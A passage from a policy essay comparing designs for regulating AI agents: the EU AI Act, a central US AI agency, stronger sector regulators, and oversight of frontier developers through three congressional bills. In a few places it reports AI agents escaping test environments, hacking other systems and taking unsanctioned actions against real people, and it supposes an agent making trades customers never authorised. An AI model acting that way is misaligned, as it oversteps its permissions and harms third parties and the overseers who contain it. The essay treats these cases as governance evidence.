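Defenders of a general law can reply that sector laws leave gaps that nobody notices until a new product falls into one. Most countries have no regulator for recruitment, for instance, but the AI Act covers software that screens applicants in any industry. According to the amendment's preamble, older product safety laws may not deal with bias, unpredictable behaviour or attacks on a model, and the AI Act adds requirements for all three.

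Sexual deepfakes are the best example in support of the reply. In Britain, Ofcom had no power to investigate Grok's creation of illegal images as a separate service. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's amended Act has prohibited companies from selling AI systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the company has taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A company therefore cannot avoid the ban by declaring a harmless purpose, and the ban applies whether or not anyone shares the images.

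But the EU had to amend the Act to achieve this, because the original did not contain the prohibition. A general law closes a gap only if it covers the particular harm. It still gives legislators existing definitions, authorities and penalties, so covering a new harm is easier than writing a law from scratch.

### Does the Act reach the laboratory?

The Commission may soon have to decide how far its powers extend into research and testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026, according to The Next Web, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

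Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to the tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the companies could answer that they never planned a real-world test.

The Commission has reasonable arguments too. A test that gets into someone else's computers has real-world effects, even if its designers didn't intend them. The Act also applies to some work before release, since a developer must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the systemic-risk threshold. If an agent ran on a model that was already on sale, the developer's duty to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of that model would already have applied. The answer may therefore differ between the two companies, depending on which models they were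 testing.

If the lawyers are right, no sector regulator is well placed to take over. California's DMV can require a permit for a test car because the car uses public roads, but a company needs no comparable permit to test an agent on its own computers. The police can investigate a break-in, but computer crimes usually require intent, and no person may have intended this one. If the agent had entered a bank's systems, the financial supervisor could question the bank about its security but would probably have no power over the company that ran the test.

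## One AI regulator, stronger sector regulators, or oversight of developers

An AI agent that breaks out of a test isn't yet working in medicine, finance or any other regulated field, so no sector regulator is expecting it. That is one argument for a regulator responsible for AI itself. Congress could instead give existing agencies stronger powers over algorithms, or set up supervision of the few companies that train the most capable models. It could also combine these plans, but AI experts are scarce, so it matters where they work.

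### One agency for AI

In 2014 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a federal robotics commission. In one of his examples, drivers reported that their Toyotas were accelerating by themselves, and the Department of Transportation had to ask NASA's engineers whether the electronics were to blame. Calo expected other agencies to face similar questions about drones, surgical robots and trading programs, and thought it wasteful for each to learn about robotics alone.

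Calo's commission would mainly have advised other agencies, lawmakers and courts. NHTSA would still have decided whether to seek a recall. This makes the plan cheap and easy to combine with agencies' existing powers, but an agency that doesn't suspect a problem won't ask for advice. Calo's idea partly exists already in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it inside his department, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

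Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) went much further, proposing an agency that would sort algorithms into classes by how unpredictable and dangerous they are. Makers of milder algorithms might only have to disclose how the algorithms work, while the most dangerous ones would need prior approval.

Tutt argues that after an accident, a court may struggle to decide whether anyone was careless, because a learning algorithm can fail in ways its makers did not predict and cannot explain. He therefore favors checking dangerous algorithms before anyone sells them. One well-staffed agency should do this better than ten agencies with a couple of specialists each, because the checking takes much the same skill whether the algorithm drives a car or trades shares. The precedent is the 1938 law in which Congress first required makers to show that new drugs were safe, after a poisonous medicine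 had killed more than 100 people.

Others have continued to discuss the idea. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from the previous Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an article by the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, *The Artificial Intelligence Commission*, due in the Georgetown Law Journal in 2027.

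The weakest step in Tutt's argument is the claim that the same expertise is enough in every sector. An engineer who knows how a model was trained still may not know whether a blood thinner is safe for a man with an ulcer. Tutt's agency would also have no specific claim to test, unlike the FDA with a drug, because a general agent has no fixed purpose.

Tutt's defenders might suggest that the agency consult doctors and financial regulators, which would bring back the coordination problem that a single agency was meant to solve. They might also suggest approving an agent for one use at a time, which would mostly move the old divisions between regulators inside the agency. If a single agency misses a flaw, it misses it in every field, because there is no second reviewer to catch it.

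One clear advantage of a central agency is that it could judge a whole task, including a mistake in the order of the steps, such as the early share sale in the care-home example.

### More power for agencies that know the field

Whether an agent has done harm often depends on facts that only a specialist would look for. Selling shares is fine if the client needs the money and has no better source of it, and renewing a prescription is fine if nothing has changed since the doctor wrote it. Sector regulators know what to ask. They also license many of the businesses involved and hear from people who have lost money or been hurt. Supporters of the sector approach conclude that Congress should give these agencies what they lack, mainly access to the software and clear authority to write rules for it.

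Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, turned this into a plan in *A Comprehensive and Distributed Approach to AI Regulation* (2023). Congress would define a class of critical algorithms, those that help decide important matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Every agency would get the same powers over critical algorithms in its own field. Each agency could subpoena data, documents and the software itself, and write binding rules on matters such as accuracy, testing and disclosure.

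Engler's plan avoids a fight over which agency regulates AI, and lets the rules for hiring software differ from those for hospital software. But he designed it for institutions that make decisions about people. An agent that trades for a customer isn't deciding whether she should get something, so it might not count as critical. Congress could widen the definition to cover software that acts on someone's behalf, but it would still have to decide who regulates an agent that both books flights and renews prescriptions.

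Each agency would also need its own experts, and the Department of Transportation turned to NASA because it lacked them. Calo's proposal would help, because agencies with the powers Engler proposes could borrow engineers from a central body with few powers of its own, and no agency would have to give up its remit.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) bears on how far the federal government has adapted its sector rules to AI. It compares the AI risks that federal documents discuss in each sector with the risks experts expect there. The comparison used 684 documents about AI from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including bills that never passed. An AI model scored how fully each document covered 14 sectors and 24 kinds of risk. In a separate three-round survey, 272 experts had rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk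 from 1 to 5.

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of those with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 (61%) | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 (57%) | 69% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 (25%) | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 (14%) | 39% |

The experts' median rating for finance was 5, or "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. To measure the mismatch, the researchers rescaled each rating to a 0–1 scale and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For fraud, the rating of 5 becomes 1, and 20% of the documents mention finance, so the mismatch is 0.8. Across all 24 risks combined, finance had the largest mismatch of any sector. When the researchers also counted how detailed the documents were, finance and health care had the largest mismatches.

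These scores are useful only for ranking sectors. Almost every sector gets a positive score, because no sector could appear in every document. The collection also omits laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, including most securities and banking law, so the study doesn't show that finance is poorly regulated. The evidence is stronger for risks from AI agents interacting with one another, which only nine of the 684 documents mention and only one discusses in detail. Existing sector law is less likely to fill that gap, because it predates such agents.

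### One model behind many agents

A third camp would start with the company that trains the model. Its case follows the supply chain:

1. Training largely settles what a model can do and how it tends to fail, and every agent built on the model inherits both.
2. A regulator that sees only one use of the model sees only part of the problem.
3. Few companies train the most capable models, so a small team of examiners could cover all of them.
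4. The developer can repair a flaw for every agent at once, whereas a broker can only stop using the agent.
5. Some failures happen before there is any product for a sector regulator to examine.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) makes claims close to the first two and reports good evidence for the fifth. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents being tested took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

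Developers have begun to give some outsiders access voluntarily. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that the companies still control how far this access extends (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding government safety standards. Their point about access is sound, because a company under commercial pressure can withdraw a voluntary promise when examiners start finding problems.

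The first claim in the list is weaker than it looks. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. It lost money at first, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better tools and a second agent as its chief executive, did much better at Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An examiner who had watched it only at Anthropic would have misjudged it. Supporters can answer that the model was always too easily swayed by persuasive customers and that tougher tests would have exposed this. They may be right about that weakness, but no examiner can test a model in every office or with every tool.

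Developer-level plans also focus on catastrophes. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have several agencies jointly grade AI hazards and set safeguards for each level, much as the Energy Department grades nuclear facilities. Examiners inside the companies would then check the safeguards. The plan has the appeal of bringing sector expertise to developers, but its levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies come from defence, intelligence, energy and health, and none is a financial regulator, so a model that sometimes sells the wrong shares could pass at the lowest level.

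Most governments face a simpler obstacle because the developer is in another country. Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official sources for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a country as having no provisions in an area only after completing a predefined search.

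Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions cover at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. About four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Bans target uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

These governments may rely on existing sector regulators because they have little power over American or Chinese developers, not because they compared the designs and preferred this one. The United States does have power over American developers, so its choice could affect how safe the models are in the other twenty jurisdictions.

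### What three bills would give the Commerce Department

Congress has three serious proposals for supervising developers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how much discretion they would give the regulator.

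| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Trahan | Senator Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Prior approval | Compliance with the government's safety standards |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
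| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to Tutt's plan, but it would license each advanced model rather than each dangerous algorithm. The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of what developers do internally. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or require people to oversee the work, which in effect would let it forbid fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

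The SAFE AI Act's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. By then developers will probably have replaced today's models several times.

A licence from the Commerce Department would determine whether a developer may release a model. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the FDA and the states' medical boards would presumably still decide whether an agent built on that model gives suitable investment advice or asks a patient the right questions. The bills therefore mostly add a regulator above the existing ones, as the EU AI Act does, and give it a narrower subject.

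The states' share has grown quickly during 2026. A bipartisan draft in June proposed to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It targeted the development of frontier models and would largely have left states to regulate how people deploy AI, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. The first FRONTIER Act, which followed on 23 July, would have stopped states from passing new laws on developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. By December, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

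That July version had Republican support, including from its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and is still before House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision. The SAFE AI Act is now the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She wants her state to be able to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

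If state laws stay in force, they will overlap with the federal rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the rules that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted on frontier developers' safety plans and incident reports. A developer could have to explain one incident to three states and the Commerce Department, which is a nuisance but reasonable while the federal regulator is new. If Congress removed the state laws on the day it passed the SAFE AI Act, developers could spend 18 months under fewer rules than they have now.

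The White House took nearly the opposite position in its national framework of March 2026. It asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write rules for AI, and to rely instead on industry-led standards and existing regulators with expertise in their fields. It also wanted federal law to override state laws on AI development. This is nominally the sector approach, but without the new powers Engler thought sector regulators would need.

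The administration has since moved towards supervising developers anyway. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. It has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. A statute would have one clear advantage over that practice because the public could read it.

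### One flaw under three designs

Suppose a developer updates its model, and in one task out of 10,000 the new version treats a customer's approval of one action as approval of similar ones. Three firms sell investment agents built on the model, and these agents begin to make trades that customers never authorised. Other firms use the model in agents that reorder medicines and renew contracts.

Tests before release would probably miss the flaw. An examiner who ran 1,000 realistic tasks would have about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to run about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If customers gave the agents ten million tasks, about 1,000 would go wrong. So under any of the three designs, a regulator would depend heavily on reports from people already harmed.

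| Design | Who learns of the trades | Who can stop them | What the design may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI agency | The agency, if firms must report small incidents | The agency, by suspending the agents or the model | Whether anyone broke financial rules and owes customers money |
| Sector regulators with Engler's powers | Investment regulators, from complaints | The same regulators, at the firms they supervise | The same flaw in medicines and contracts |
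| Oversight of developers | The developer, and the Commerce Department if the harm is serious enough to report | The developer, by repairing the model; the department, by restricting it | Losses too small to report |

Investment regulators would probably hear about the problem first. A customer who sees a sale she didn't order complains to the firm, and American brokers already have to report customers' complaints to FINRA. Unauthorised trading is an old offence among human brokers, so FINRA's staff would recognise it. If the law counted these agents as critical, the Securities and Exchange Commission could use Engler's subpoena to get the agents' records and trace the problem to the model. It could then make the three firms switch their agents off, but it would have no particular reason to think about medicines.

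Complaints would work less well if the customer had connected a general agent to her account herself, because the broker could reasonably tell her to complain to somebody else.

The Commerce Department might never learn of the trades. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act, which found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. They found the same omission in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. A federal law with a similar threshold would leave 1,000 modest losses uncounted, no matter how quickly it required the developer to report a disaster.

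Even if a developer reported an incident, other regulators might not learn of it. According to PolicyRisk, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have had developers report critical safety incidents to an Under Secretary through a confidential channel. Confidentiality would not necessarily stop the department from alerting the Securities and Exchange Commission, but someone at the department would have to recognise that a model's unusual behaviour was also a securities problem.

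The department's strongest power is to suspend the model, which would stop the trades but also cut off everyone who uses the model to write software or translate letters. A repair by the developer would work much better and would protect people buying medicines as well as investors, which is a major advantage of dealing with developers directly. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would give the developer a reason to make the repair quickly, though perhaps not for the investors' sake. A pharmacy that filled an unwanted order appears to be a third party, but it is less clear that a customer counts as one when the agent was working for her.

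A central agency could receive the complaints about trades, medicines and contracts together, which gives it the best chance of spotting the pattern. But it would also receive many trivial ones. An official with no experience of brokers might assume that a customer reporting an unauthorised sale had approved it and later regretted it, and close the file.

The quickest way to protect everyone would be for FINRA to pass its complaints to the developer, which could then fix the model. The sector approach allows this. But if a pharmacy board contacted the developer six weeks later about unwanted medicines, the developer, which had caused both problems, would be the only organisation that knew about both.
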